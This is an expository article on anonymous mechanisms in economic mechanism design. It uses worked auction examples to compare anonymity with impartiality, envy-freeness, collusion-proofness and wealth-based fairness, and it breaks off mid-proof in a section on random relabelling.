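# Anonymous mechanisms and fairness: should allocations depend only on bids?

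## What is an anonymous mechanism?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for people whose preferences the rule-writer does not know. A government may want to give a licence to the firm that values it most, or a manager may want to give each job to the worker who can finish it soonest, but only the firms and workers know these facts, and they may gain by misstating them. A *mechanism* is a rule that maps the reports of such people (the agents) to an allocation and payments. In an *anonymous* mechanism, which many papers call symmetric, the outcome depends on the reports and not on who made them, so if two agents exchange their reports, they exchange their outcomes. A mechanism is *name-dependent* if its outcome can change when the same reports come from different agents. An agent's name, or identity, is the label she has before anyone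 reports, along with whatever the designer knows about her, such as her past bids or the size of her firm.

Much of the theory concerns auctions, and a small auction is enough to introduce the rest of the vocabulary.

### A second-price auction with three bidders

Ana, Ben and Chloe want the same painting, which is worth 90 to Ana, 70 to Ben and 40 to Chloe. These values are private, so each bidder knows only their own and the seller knows none of them. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, which is their report. The allocation rule gives the painting to the highest bidder. Under the payment rule, the winner pays the second-highest bid and the losers pay nothing. The winner's payoff is their value minus their payment, and a loser's payoff is zero. If all three bid their values, Ana wins, pays 70 and has a payoff of 20.

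No bidder can do better than to bid her value. Suppose a bidder has value v and the highest rival bid is h. If she bids more than h, she wins and pays h, and if she bids less, she loses, so her bid determines whether she wins but not the price. She wants to win when v is above h and lose when v is below it, and bidding v achieves this for every h. Ben could beat Ana only by bidding above 90, and he would then pay 90 for a painting worth 70 to him. Ana could lower her bid to 75 without changing the outcome, but at 65 she would lose the painting and her payoff of 20. A strategy that is best whatever the others do is a *dominant strategy*, and a mechanism is *truthful* (economists often say strategy-proof) if reporting the truth is a dominant strategy for every agent.

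The economist William Vickrey described the second-price auction in 1961. Its generalisation, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, picks the allocation with the greatest total value and makes each agent pay for the loss that her presence causes the others. Without Ana, Ben would get the painting, which he values at 70, so she pays 70. When there are several identical units and each bidder wants one, all the winners pay the same price. Ashlagi and Serizawa (2011), in *Characterizing Vickrey allocation rule by anonymity*, give an example with three units and six agents whose values are 5, 3, 7, 5, 2 and 3. The agents with values 7, 5 and 5 each get a unit and pay 3, the highest value among the agents who get nothing. When the items are chores, VCG minimises total cost instead, so each job goes to the agent who can do it at the lowest cost, and she receives the second-lowest cost as payment.

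Not every familiar auction is truthful. Suppose the winner has to pay her own bid, as in a first-price auction. Bidding one's value now guarantees a payoff of zero, so everyone bids less, and how much less depends on what each bidder expects of the others. The usual tool here is the *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*: a strategy for each bidder, telling her what to bid at each value she might have, such that each strategy is best on average given her beliefs about the others' values and strategies. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, find one by guessing that everybody uses the same increasing strategy s and then checking the guess. They do it for two bidders, and three are no harder. Let all values be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A bidder with value v who bids as if her value were z wins when both rivals have values below z, which happens with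 probability z², so her expected payoff is

(v − s(z)) · z².

In equilibrium, the best z must be v. Setting the derivative to zero at z = v gives 2v² = d/dv [s(v) · v²], so s(v) = 2v/3. With n bidders, each bids (n − 1)v/n, so bids rise towards values as n grows. If our three bidders' values run from 0 to 100 instead, Ana bids 60, Ben about 47 and Chloe about 27. Ana wins again and pays 60.

The *approximation ratio* of a mechanism is the worst-case factor by which it falls short of a stated benchmark, so a ratio of 1 is perfect. Let the benchmark be the highest value among the bidders. The second-price auction with truthful bids always gives the painting to whoever values it most, so its ratio is 1. A fair lottery among the three bidders produces an average value of (90 + 70 + 40)/3, or about 67, which falls short of 90 by a factor of 1.35. But the lottery does worst when only one bidder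 values the painting. If it were worth 90 to Ana and nothing to the others, the lottery would produce 30 on average, so its approximation ratio is 3.

The ratio depends heavily on the benchmark. If the seller compares revenue with the highest value, the second-price auction has no finite ratio, because with values of 90, 0 and 0 it brings in nothing. Some papers also invert the ratio. For example, Roughgarden and his co-authors report that every Bayes–Nash equilibrium of a first-price auction achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible expected value, which is a ratio of at most about 1.58 in the convention used here.

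### Exchanging reports, exchanging outcomes

Write b(i) for the report of agent i, x(i, b) for what she receives when the full list of reports is b, and p(i, b) for what she pays. A permutation π is a reshuffling of the n agents. Let b∘π be the list in which each agent i hands in the report that agent π(i) handed in before. The mechanism is anonymous if, for every list of reports b, every permutation π and every agent i,

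x(i, b∘π) = x(π(i), b)  and  p(i, b∘π) = p(π(i), b).

In an anonymous mechanism, agents who exchange reports also exchange the allocations and payments that came with them. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chloe exchange their bids of 90, 70 and 40 so that Chloe bids 90, Ana 70 and Ben 40, then Chloe wins a second-price auction and pays 70.

Equivalently, an anonymous mechanism uses the same allocation function and payment function for every agent, whereas a general mechanism needs a separate pair for each. Each function takes the agent's own report and then the others' reports, whose order doesn't matter. Deb and Pai (2017), in *Discrimination via Symmetric Auctions*, define symmetric auctions this way and point out that first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions (in which losers pay their bids too) all qualify. An auction in which the lowest bid wins would also qualify, because the definition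 requires only that the rules be the same for everyone, not that they treat high and low bids sensibly.

Voters in an election all share a single outcome, so there are no individual allocations to permute. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) therefore calls a voting mechanism anonymous if permuting the reported values among the voters never changes the outcome.

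The definition also assumes that one agent could have made another's report. If Ana is bidding for a painting and Ben is bidding for the wall it hangs on, swapping their bids is meaningless. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) notes that VCG is not anonymous in general, but is when all agents have the same set of possible types and the same utility function.

Ashlagi, Dobzinski and Lavi (2012), in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Anonymous Scheduling Mechanisms*, use a definition that looks much weaker. Their agents are machines, each of which reports how long it would need for each job. The definition considers only two machines at a time. If machine i gets a set of jobs, and then i and another machine i′ swap reports while all other reports stay the same, i′ must get that set. The definition doesn't restrict payments or the other machines' jobs, so those jobs may change hands when i and i′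 swap reports. The authors call the requirement rather weak.

This definition is stronger than it looks, though. Suppose only that when two bidders exchange reports, each report's outcome moves with it. In the three-bidder example, Ana exchanges her bid of 90 for Ben's 70, Ben then exchanges the 90 for Chloe's 40, and Chloe exchanges the 90 for the 70 that Ana now holds. Ana has her 90 again, but Ben now has the 40 and Chloe the 70. The 90 was part of every exchange, so its outcome never changed. Ana's outcome is therefore unaffected by a swap between Ben and Chloe, which is the condition on third parties that the definition seemed to leave out. Ashlagi and Serizawa note in a footnote to their own pairwise definition that any permutation is a chain of two-agent swaps, so the pairwise and full versions are equivalent. As far as the allocation goes, Ashlagi, Dobzinski and Lavi give up only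 the requirement on ties.

### Why ties need an exemption

Suppose Ana and Ben each bid 70 for an indivisible painting and Chloe bids 40. If Ana and Ben exchange bids, the list of bids stays the same, so a mechanism that works from the list must produce the same result. But anonymity requires Ana and Ben to exchange outcomes too. Both conditions can hold only if their outcomes were already equal, and they can't both get the painting. Unless the seller keeps it, the tie must be broken by either the bidders' names or a coin toss.

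Breaking ties at random keeps the full definition intact, provided x stands for a probability of winning. In Deb and Pai's paper, k bidders who tie for the highest bid each win with probability 1/k. The scheduling paper deals only with deterministic mechanisms, which cannot break ties at random, so it requires anonymity only when there are "no ties", meaning that no two machines report the same time for the same job.

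A smaller exemption, covering only swaps between identical agents, fails once there are three agents. Kondo and Serizawa (2015), in *Notions of anonymity for object assignment*, prove this for handing out n objects to n agents without money, and their argument carries over to the painting. Suppose Ana and Ben each bid 70, Chloe bids 40, and the rule picks Ana.

1. Ben and Chloe exchange bids. Ana was not involved, so she still wins.
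2. Ana and Ben exchange bids, 70 against 40. Ben takes over the winning bid and wins.
3. Ana and Chloe exchange bids, 40 against 70. Ben was not involved, so he still wins.

The bids are back to 70, 70 and 40, but the winner is now Ben. Every swap was between bidders with different bids, so the exemption has to cover every list of bids that contains a tie, not only swaps between equal bidders. Kondo and Serizawa conclude that, for their problem, impartiality makes randomisation almost inevitable.

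Breaking ties by name hardly matters in a truthful second-price auction. If Ana and Ben both value the painting at 70 and the rule favours whoever comes first in the alphabet, Ana gets it and pays 70, so both have a payoff of zero. Ashlagi and Serizawa use this idea to define a milder condition, "anonymity in welfare", under which agents who swap values swap payoffs but not necessarily goods. VCG for identical units satisfies it however ties are broken. The tie-break matters more in a first-price auction, because two bidders with equal values will both bid below those values, so whoever wins the tie makes a profit.

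### Rules that use names

Outside of ties, name-dependence is usually easy to recognise. Here are three ways of favouring Ben.

The seller can give one bidder a discount by counting his bid as 25 higher than it is. If he wins, he pays the highest rival bid minus 25.

She can set a *reserve price* (the lowest price at which she will sell) of 80 for Ana alone. If Ana bids less than 80, her bid doesn't count, and if Ana wins, she pays at least 80. The auction is otherwise second-price.

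Or she can hold a first-price auction and give Ben a right of first refusal, which lets him take the painting by matching the best rival bid. His report is the highest price he is willing to match. If he wins, he pays the best rival bid, whereas any other winner pays their own bid.

| Rule | Ana 90, Ben 70, Chloe 40 | Ana 70, Ben 90, Chloe 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain second-price auction | Ana wins, pays 70 | Ben wins, pays 70 |
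| Discount of 25 for Ben | Ben wins, pays 65 | Ben wins, pays 45 |
| Reserve price of 80 for Ana only | Ana wins, pays 80 | Ben wins, pays 40 |
| First refusal for Ben | Ana wins, pays 90 | Ben wins, pays 70 |

The first row is the only one in which Ana and Ben swap outcomes when they swap bids. With these numbers, only the discount changes who wins. The other two non-anonymous rules still give the painting to the highest bidder, but Ben would pay less than Ana for a winning bid of 90. A reserve price of 80 for everybody would be anonymous, since whoever bid 90 would pay 80.

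Name-dependence has no particular connection with truthfulness. The discount and the special reserve price both leave truthful bidding dominant, because a bidder's payment still does not depend on her own bid. Under first refusal, truthful bidding is dominant for Ben but not for Ana and Chloe, who have to shade their bids as in any first-price auction. Ashlagi and Serizawa give a starker example with two agents, in which the first gets the good at a price of 1 if she reports a value of at least 1, and otherwise the second gets it free. Neither agent can gain by lying, though the mechanism is far from anonymous.

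Anonymity in this sense also differs from secrecy. An auction where bidders sit in one room with their names on their paddles is anonymous if the highest bid wins and everyone faces the same payment rule. A telephone auction where no bidder learns who the others are is name-dependent if the auctioneer takes 25 off Ben's price. Secrecy guarantees anonymity only when it extends to whoever computes the outcome, as with a secret ballot, where the counters cannot tell whose vote is whose. A roll-call vote is public but still anonymous, because it gives every vote the same weight.

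### Values and bids

In a *direct* mechanism agents report their values, while in an *indirect* one they do something else, usually bid, and the bid need not equal the value. The revelation principle connects the two. Given any bidding game and an equilibrium of it with strategies s₁, …, sₙ, we can build a direct mechanism that collects the values, works out the bid each agent's strategy would have produced, and runs the original game on those bids. Reporting truthfully is an equilibrium of the new mechanism and gives the same outcomes as the original equilibrium. For example, the first-price auction with three bidders and uniform values becomes a direct mechanism in which the bidder with the highest reported value wins and pays two thirds of that value.

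That direct mechanism is anonymous because all three bidders used the same strategy, but bidders can use different ones. Suppose that values in the second-price auction never exceed 100, and that Chloe always bids 100 while Ana and Ben always bid zero. Chloe wins the painting and pays nothing. Ana could win only by bidding above 100, and would then pay 100, so she has no reason to change her bid, and neither does Ben. These strategies form a Bayes–Nash equilibrium of an anonymous auction. However, the direct version gives the painting to Chloe whatever values the three bidders report, so swapping Ana's and Chloe's values does not swap their outcomes. The direct version is not anonymous because the strategies built into it depend on who each bidder is.

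This equilibrium disappears when there are three or more bidders and any positive reserve price. Blume, Heidhues and colleagues (2006), in *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction*, show that truthful bidding is then the only equilibrium. But asymmetric equilibria also arise in first-price auctions when bidders' values come from different distributions. Azrieli and Jain (2018), in *Symmetric mechanism design*, find that anonymous rules can produce a wide range of discriminatory outcomes in Bayes–Nash equilibrium, but not in dominant strategies. Any theorem about anonymous mechanisms therefore has to specify whether the bidding game or the direct mechanism behind it is anonymous. Ashlagi, Dobzinski and Lavi state that their scheduling result is about direct mechanisms and extends to indirect ones only where the equilibrium is symmetric.

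What a report may contain also matters. In a footnote, Deb and Pai describe a seller who wants to favour one of two bidders and asks each for a value and a name. Whoever gives the favoured name is treated better. If both give it, the seller knows that one is lying and punishes both, so in equilibrium both tell the truth. Swapping the two messages swaps the outcomes, so the mechanism is formally symmetric even though its purpose is to favour one bidder. Deb and Pai exclude such mechanisms by letting each bidder submit only a single number, with the highest number winning if it meets the reserve.

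## Why might ignoring identities count as fair?

Some reasons for calling anonymous rules fair are moral. An anonymous rule does not favour anyone because of a label, and people who did not know who they would turn out to be might all accept it. Other reasons are practical. A seller who cannot use names cannot use them to help friends, and names are often easy to fake. These reasons support somewhat different conclusions, and not all of them lead to full anonymity.

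### Impartiality between names

The classic statement of the impartiality argument is about voting. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when a group chooses between two options, A and B, simple majority is the only voting rule that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, even if it is a tie. It must be anonymous, meaning that exchanging votes between voters never changes the result. It must be neutral between the options, meaning that if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. And it must respond to votes, so that if A is winning or tied and one voter moves towards A, A wins.

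Hansen (2009) gives a short proof in *Kenneth O. May*. Under anonymity, only the vote counts matter. Suppose the counts are equal and A wins. If every voter switches sides, neutrality requires B to win, but the counts are unchanged, so A must win. Equal counts must therefore produce a tie, and by responsiveness one more vote breaks it. Hansen also gives a rule that violates only anonymity, majority voting in which the first voter's vote counts twice, so the other three conditions don't rule out that privilege.

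May named his second condition "anonymity" and remarked that a more usual label was equality. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018) examine whether the two are the same in *Equitable Voting Rules*. Their main example is a small representative democracy with nine voters in three counties. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the three representatives then vote. If voters 1 to 5 support A and voters 6 to 9 support B, A carries two counties and wins. If voters 5 and 9 exchange votes, B carries two counties and wins. So the rule is not anonymous, yet it is hard to say which voter it favours, because any voter can take any other's place, provided that the rest of the county moves too.

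Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule equitable if, for any two voters, some reshuffling of the whole electorate puts the first in the second's place without ever changing a result. The county system passes this test, but a dictatorship does not. Packel (1980), in *Transitive Permutation Groups and Equipotent Voting Rules*, had already proposed equipotency, a weaker fairness condition than anonymity, and found that May's theorem fails if it replaces anonymity. Rules that give every voter the same role can still let a small group decide the result. For example, 100 voters could be arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, with an option winning if everyone in some row and some column votes for it, and majority rule applying otherwise. Nineteen voters can then decide the result, although every voter sits in one row and one column.

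The same gap exists in auctions. Ana, Ben and Chloe sit at a round table, with Ben on Ana's left, Chloe on Ben's and Ana on Chloe's. The highest bidder wins and pays whatever the person on her left bid. With bids of 90, 70 and 40, Ana wins and pays 70. If Ana and Ben exchange bids, Ben wins and pays 40, so the auction is not anonymous. But if all three bids move one seat round the table, the win and the payment move with them, so no seat is better than another.

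Anonymity requires more than impartiality between individuals. It also requires that the outcome not depend on who sits next to whom or who lives in whose county. This extra requirement is reasonable, since it rules out gerrymandering, for instance, but it needs a separate argument.

### From impartiality to the Vickrey auction

May showed that anonymity has strong implications when combined with a few other conditions. Ashlagi and Serizawa prove a similar theorem for sales.

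In their model, a seller has m identical units and faces more than m agents, each of whom wants one. An agent's value for a unit can be any non-negative number. The seller must hand out every unit, uses no lotteries and never pays anybody. Ties make full anonymity impossible, so the theorem uses the weaker condition of anonymity in welfare, under which agents who swap values swap payoffs. It also requires truthfulness and *individual rationality*, meaning that no agent ends up worse off than if she had stayed away. The Vickrey rule, which is VCG for identical units, is the only rule that satisfies all three conditions, up to tie-breaking.

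One step of the proof matters well beyond this theorem. *Equal treatment of equals* is the condition that agents with the same report get the same outcome, and full anonymity implies it, for the same reason that it runs into trouble with ties. If b(i) = b(j) and π swaps only i and j, then b∘π = b, so

x(i, b) = x(i, b∘π) = x(π(i), b) = x(j, b).

Replacing x with p in the same line shows that the two agents pay the same. Replacing x with payoffs shows that anonymity in welfare gives equal payoffs to agents with equal values.

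With one painting and two bidders, this is nearly enough to prove the theorem. Suppose Ana values the painting at 90, Ben values it at 70, and the rule gives it to Ben at price p.

1. Ben must be willing to take part, so p is at most 70. Ana gets nothing, so she cannot pay anything either, and her payoff is zero.
2. Let Ben's value rise to 90. He must still win and still pay p. If he lost or paid more, he would gain by reporting 70, and if he paid less, he should have reported 90 in the first place.
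3. Both bidders now have a value of 90, but Ben's payoff is at least 20 and Ana's is zero. Equal values have produced unequal payoffs, which is a contradiction.

So Ana must win. As long as she wins, her price cannot depend on her own bid, and it has to be 70. If it were 80, she would win at a loss when her value was 75. If it were 60 and her value were 65, she would not win by bidding truthfully, but she would gain 5 by bidding 90.

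Economists already knew that the Vickrey rule was the only truthful and individually rational rule in this model that always gives the units to those who value them most. Ashlagi and Serizawa replace that last requirement with impartiality and show that efficiency still follows. Given the other two requirements, a government that cared only about allocating its licences impartially would therefore end up with the same auction as one that cared only about efficiency. This supports the argument for impartiality by showing that treating people alike need not waste the goods.

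Impartiality alone does not achieve this. Ashlagi and Serizawa describe a rule for two agents in which the one with the lower value gets the good and pays the other's value. This rule satisfies anonymity in welfare, but nobody would want to take part in it. In another of their examples, the agent with the higher value wins and pays twice the other's value, while the loser pays the winner's value. That rule is truthful as well as anonymous in welfare, but if Ana values the painting at 90 and Ben values it at 70, Ana would pay 140 for it and Ben would pay 90 and get nothing.

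The theorem also assumes that the seller must sell the painting and cannot pay bidders. Without both assumptions, impartiality doesn't single out the Vickrey rule. If she may keep the painting, a second-price auction with the same reserve price for everybody meets all three conditions. *Optimal Discrimination-Free Auctions* studies a family of such auctions, in which the top bidder's reserve price is a function of the losing bids. If she may pay bidders, she could run the Vickrey auction and pay every bidder 5 for taking part.

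### Choosing without knowing who you are

Ashlagi and Serizawa motivate anonymity by taking the viewpoint of agents "ignorant of their own valuations or identities". This resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. But it matters a great deal whether agents are ignorant of their identities or of their valuations.

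If people don't know who they are, every rule looks impartial to them, so their ignorance gives no special support to anonymous rules. Suppose someone knows that the values are 90, 70 and 40 but not whether she is Ana, Ben or Chloe. Even a rule that gives Ana the painting for free looks impartial to her, because she and the others each have a one-in-three chance of being Ana. She may well prefer this rule to a second-price auction. If she cares about her average payoff and gets no share of the seller's revenue, the gift to Ana is worth 90/3 = 30 to her and the auction only 20/3, or about 7.

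Suppose instead that the bidder knows her name but not her value, and that every assignment of the three values to the three bidders is equally likely. A second-price auction gives each bidder an average payoff of about 7. If Ben has his discount of 25, his average payoff rises to about 17, while Ana's and Chloe's fall to about 3. This version of the argument counts against naming favourites, but it is not an argument for full anonymity, because the round-table auction also gives every seat the same prospects. It also assumes that all bidders are equally likely to have a high value. If everyone knows that Ana is a rich collector, the second-price auction gives her better prospects than the others before anyone bids.

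### Favouritism and collusion

The case against letting officials use names is easier to make. Suppose a seller cares about one bidder's gains as much as her own revenue. In *Favoritism and Anonymity in Auctions*, Arozamena and Weinschelbaum (2015) work out the auction that is best for the seller and this favourite together. The seller compares the favourite's actual value with the *virtual values* of the others. A virtual value is v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F is the distribution the seller believes the bidder's value comes from and f is its density. It is always below v except at the top of the range. If values are uniform between 0 and 100, the virtual value is 2v − 100. If Ben is the favourite, his value of 70 beats any rival's value below 85, and even a value of 10 would beat a rival's value of 50.

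An anonymous rule makes this impossible, but it leaves the seller other tools. In *Optimal Nondiscriminatory Auctions with Favoritism*, Arozamena, Shunda and Weinschelbaum look for the best auction for a seller who has favourites but may not discriminate. She sets a reserve price or an entry fee, which is lower if she has more favourites or cares more about them. If the object sells, the bidder with the highest value wins. Her favouritism therefore affects how often the object sells and at what price, but her favourites cannot win it from someone who values it more. They add that, at least under some conditions, the ban on discrimination raises the seller's expected revenue, which matters when the seller is an official and the revenue belongs to the public. Other anonymous auctions, however, need not give the object to the bidder who values it most. Deb and Pai show that a seller who can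 choose the payment rule freely may favour particular bidders through rules that never mention them.

Anonymity does even less to prevent corruption among the bidders. In the second-price auction, Ben can agree to bid 40 instead of 70, which costs him nothing and saves Ana 30. Hagen (2019), in *Collusion-proof and Fair Auctions*, studies rules for selling one good that give bidders with equal values equal payoffs and are safe against such agreements, meaning that no group can help one of its members without hurting another. If values can lie anywhere in an interval, the only such rules are trivial ones, in which each bidder's payoff is the same whatever the values are. Offering the painting to Ben alone at a fixed price is safe against collusion, but it treats Ben differently from everyone else.

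Hagen finds an exception when there are gaps between the possible values. Suppose values are multiples of 10 up to 100. The seller keeps the painting unless somebody reports 100. In that case, one of the bidders who reported 100 gets it for 95, and every loser receives 5. All the payoffs are then equal, and nobody with a value of 90 or less wants to pay 95. This auction is very limited, though, since Ana, Ben and Chloe could never buy the painting.

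### Names that can be faked

Sometimes a seller would like to treat bidders differently based on who they are, but cannot. *The Value of Knowing Your Enemy* (Tzamos and Wilkens, 2018) describes a search engine that auctions advertising slots. On some queries the top bid is far above the second, and the search engine would like to charge the top bidder a premium. A large advertiser can use its bargaining power to insist on the same terms as others. Small advertisers lack that power, but they are numerous and can copy their accounts to blend in with the rest.

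This explains why a seller might settle for an anonymous auction, but it isn't a moral argument. The seller gives the large advertiser equal terms because it is strong, and the small one equal terms because it is hard to identify. In a market where every bidder needs a verified licence, the same reasoning would permit discrimination.

Anonymity also does not remove the need to check that each account belongs to a different person, just as "one person, one vote" requires an electoral roll as well as a rule for counting votes. Suppose the seller offers the painting at a fixed price of 50 and draws the buyer at random from those who accept. If Ana and Ben both accept, each has a one-half chance. If Ana opens four more accounts, her chance rises to five in six. Because the rule treats every account alike, it favours people who have several. In a second-price auction for one item, by contrast,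 a second account can only raise the price its owner pays. An auction resists fake names if extra bids do not benefit the person who submits them, and an anonymous rule may or may not have this property.

### Equal treatment and envy

Two other formal definitions of fairness are closely related to anonymity. The weaker one, equal treatment of equals, requires nothing when bids differ. Suppose that Ana and Ben are the only bidders for a painting, and the seller tosses a coin if their bids are equal but otherwise gives it to Ben. This rule satisfies equal treatment of equals, even though Ana loses whenever the bids differ, which is almost always, no matter how much she bids.

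*Envy-freeness* requires that no agent would rather have another's goods and payment than her own. Each agent makes this comparison using her own value for the goods, so envy-freeness, unlike anonymity, is judged from the viewpoint of people who know who they are. Neither condition implies the other.

Selling at the fixed price of 50 to a random willing buyer is anonymous and truthful, but it leaves envy. If Ben wins the draw, Ana gets nothing and would have gained 40 from his deal. Before the draw nobody envies anybody, since Ana and Ben have the same chance of winning and Chloe does not want to buy at 50. Envy can also arise without a lottery. Under Ashlagi and Serizawa's rule that charges the winner 140 and the loser 90, Ben would rather get the painting for 140, a loss of 70 to him, than pay 90 and get nothing.

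Conversely, a second-price auction that breaks ties in Ben's favour is not fully anonymous, because it uses his name, yet no bidder envies another. The winner always pays the highest losing bid, a price at which no loser wants to buy. When Ben wins a tie, he pays his full value, so he gains nothing from the tie-break.

| Rule | Fully anonymous | Equal average payoffs for equal values | No envy once the result is known |
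| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-price auction, random ties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second-price auction, ties go to Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Price of 50, random willing buyer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second-price auction, discount of 25 for Ben | No | No | No |

The second row is a somewhat weak example, because the name matters only in a tie and never affects a payoff. Stronger examples are hard to find among truthful rules. Ashlagi and Serizawa review two results for rules that are both truthful and efficient. Pápai showed that freedom from envy implies anonymity in welfare for these rules, and Yengin showed that equal payoffs for equals is equivalent to anonymity in welfare. Tierney (2022) obtains a partial converse to Pápai's result for auctions of packages of goods: anonymity in welfare rules out envy if payoffs also vary continuously and the rule resists certain manipulations by pairs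 of agents. The differences disappear in the setting of the Vickrey theorem, where, as Hashimoto records, replacing anonymity with efficiency, envy-freeness or equal treatment of equals still leaves only the Vickrey rule.

Anonymity and envy-freeness also lead to different conclusions when agents can buy several different goods. VCG still satisfies anonymity in welfare, but Pápai showed that neither VCG nor any other truthful and efficient rule in its family is envy-free for all possible values. Someone who insists on envy-freeness for all values must therefore give up that whole family of rules, whereas a defender of anonymity can keep VCG.

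### Wealth behind the bids

All the conditions above take the bids as given. The main objection to treating anonymity as fairness is that bids reflect the world outside the auction, including who is rich and who started at a disadvantage. A firm that could never get a first contract has less experience and higher costs than its rivals, and a rule that depends only on bids will reject it again.

Huesmann and Wambach (2025), in *When Money Shouldn’t Buy*, make the part about wealth precise. In their model a person gets a benefit x from an object and a utility h(e) from wealth e, where each extra unit of wealth adds less than the one before. The most she will pay is the amount k that leaves her exactly as well off with the object as without it:

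x + h(e − k) = h(e).

Here k rises with the benefit, but also with wealth. Suppose h is the logarithm, so that k = e(1 − e₀^(−x)), where e₀ is the constant 2.718… The share of wealth a person will pay then depends only on the benefit. Suppose also that Ana's wealth is 1,000, Ben's is 500 and Chloe's is 200. Their bids of 90, 70 and 40 are 9%, 14% and 20% of their wealth, so Chloe would benefit most from the painting and Ana least, but the second-price auction gives it to Ana. If Ana and Chloe exchanged bids, they would exchange outcomes, as anonymity requires. But Chloe has no reason to bid 90, because with a wealth of 200 she would rather keep her money than pay more than 40. She would bid 200 if she had Ana's wealth.

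This may not trouble anyone when the good is a painting, but Huesmann and Wambach are concerned with goods such as schooling and health care. They call an allocation *discrimination-free* if who gets what does not depend on wealth. This differs from equal treatment of equals because it counts two people as equals if they would benefit equally, however much they own. It also differs from anonymity, since the outcome of a second-price auction can depend on wealth even though the auction is anonymous, while a rule under which people choose in alphabetical order depends on names but not on wealth.

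The common remedy is to ban payments, and Huesmann and Wambach find that its merits depend on how unequal wealth is. When inequality is high, any allocation that a truthful rule can achieve without letting wealth matter is also possible without payments. When inequality is low, charging a price can sometimes do better. The price must be low enough that even the poorest people with a large benefit will pay it, and high enough that even the richest people with a small benefit will not. Such a price exists only if wealth levels are close together and nobody's benefit falls between large and small.

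One reply to the objection is that anonymity concerns only the procedure, which gives no weight to who is bidding. The complaint on Chloe's behalf is about the outcome and a distribution of wealth that the seller did not create. Someone can think that the auction treated Chloe fairly but her society did not, and that taxes and schools are the way to correct this.

The distinction is sound, but if anonymity is only about procedure, a public authority cannot cite its anonymous auction as proof that the right people got the licences. Leaving the remedy to others also demands a lot of them. Huesmann and Wambach consider a designer who knows everyone's wealth and has one kind of object to assign, where benefits can take any value in a range. The only ways to be both efficient and discrimination-free are equivalent to equalising wealth completely and then using prices. Anonymity also forbids the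 designer from adjusting prices to each bidder's wealth, because that would use their identities. Much therefore depends on whether anyone outside the auction will provide the remedy. Governments that doubt this sometimes give bid preferences to small or disadvantaged firms.

### Measuring who gains what

Finster, Loiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Equitable Auctions*, judge the fairness of an auction's outcome by each winner's surplus, meaning value minus payment. One auction is more equitable than another with the same winners if the gap in surplus between any two winners is never larger and is sometimes smaller. They argue that these gaps matter because, when firms find it hard to borrow, auction profits affect who can invest and who survives to bid again.

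Suppose there are two identical paintings, so Ana and Ben both win. In a *uniform-price* auction, they both pay the highest losing bid, 40, and their surpluses are 50 and 30. In a *pay-as-bid* auction, each winner pays her own bid. If the three values are independent and uniform between 0 and 100, Finster and colleagues' equilibrium formula gives bids of about 33 for Ana and 29 for Ben. Their surpluses are then about 57 and 41, so the gap between them is about 16 instead of 20. On average over all possible values, the seller earns the same from both auctions.

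This ranking holds when each bidder's value is private and the density of values is log-concave, as with uniform and exponential distributions. However, Finster and colleagues construct a distribution for which uniform pricing produces the smaller variance in winners' surpluses. When the goods are worth the same to everybody but bidders have different estimates, as with a licence that every firm could resell at one price, uniform pricing gives all winners the same surplus and is the best choice. When values are partly private and partly common, the seller can charge each winner a mixture of her own bid and the highest losing bid.

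Both auctions are anonymous, but they differ in envy-freeness, and in the example the auction with the larger gap in surplus does better on that test. Under pay-as-bid, Ana pays 33 for a painting that Ben gets for 29, so she envies him even though her surplus is larger. Finster and colleagues see this as a weakness of envy-freeness, because an outcome can pass the test with very unequal gains as long as everyone faces the same price. Someone who thinks fairness means equal prices will disagree.

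A designer can go further and equalise surplus among all bidders by paying those who get nothing. Finster and colleagues show that this is possible in a Bayes–Nash equilibrium for any allocation rule under which a higher report never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. Their example is a fishing cooperative that gives its quotas to the members who can use them most profitably but wants every member to gain equally.

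Even then, the measure depends only on surplus in money, not on how much the bidders owned beforehand. The variance of winners' surpluses is itself anonymous, because it stays the same if the winners swap surpluses. If one winner gains 57 and another 41, the variance is the same even if the smaller gain always goes to the poorer bidder.

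## When can identities be ignored at no cost?

Requiring anonymity often doesn't make a mechanism worse if the designer may use a lottery, because she can take any truthful mechanism that depends on names and shuffle the names at random. This method is called *random relabelling*.

### Shuffling the names

Think of a name-dependent mechanism as a set of n numbered places, some better than others. Random relabelling has three steps.

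1. Before looking at any report, draw one of the n! ways of assigning the agents to the places, all equally likely.
2. Enter each agent's report in the place she drew, and run the mechanism.
3. Give each agent the allocation and payment that belong to her place.

Suppose only Ana and Ben want the painting, and the seller doubles Ben's bid before comparing it with Ana's. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, so Ben pays half of Ana's bid if he wins, and Ana pays twice Ben's if she wins. Neither price depends on the winner's own bid, so the auction is truthful. The seller can relabel the auction by tossing a coin to decide whose bid to double.

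| Result of the toss | Ana 90, Ben 70 | Ana 70, Ben 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben's bid counts double | Ben wins, pays 45 | Ben wins, pays 35 |
| Ana's bid counts double | Ana wins, pays 35 | Ana wins, pays 45 |

The average of the two rows is anonymous, although neither row is anonymous by itself. With bids of 90 and 70, each bidder wins half the time, and the average payments are 17.50 for Ana and 22.50 for Ben. If they swap bids, their average payments swap too.

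The general proof needs a little notation. Let σ(i) be the place that agent i draws. Place j then holds the report of agent σ⁻¹(j), so the mechanism works from the list b∘σ⁻¹. Agent i's average allocation is

x̂(i, b) = (1/n!) Σ_σ x(σ(i), b∘σ⁻¹),

where the sum runs over all permutations σ. The formula for payments is the same with p in place of x.

Suppose the agents now exchange reports according to a permutation π, so that the list becomes b∘π. Let τ = σ∘π⁻¹. As σ runs through all the permutations, so does τ. Since σ(i) = τ(π(i)) and b∘π∘σ⁻¹ = b∘τ⁻¹,

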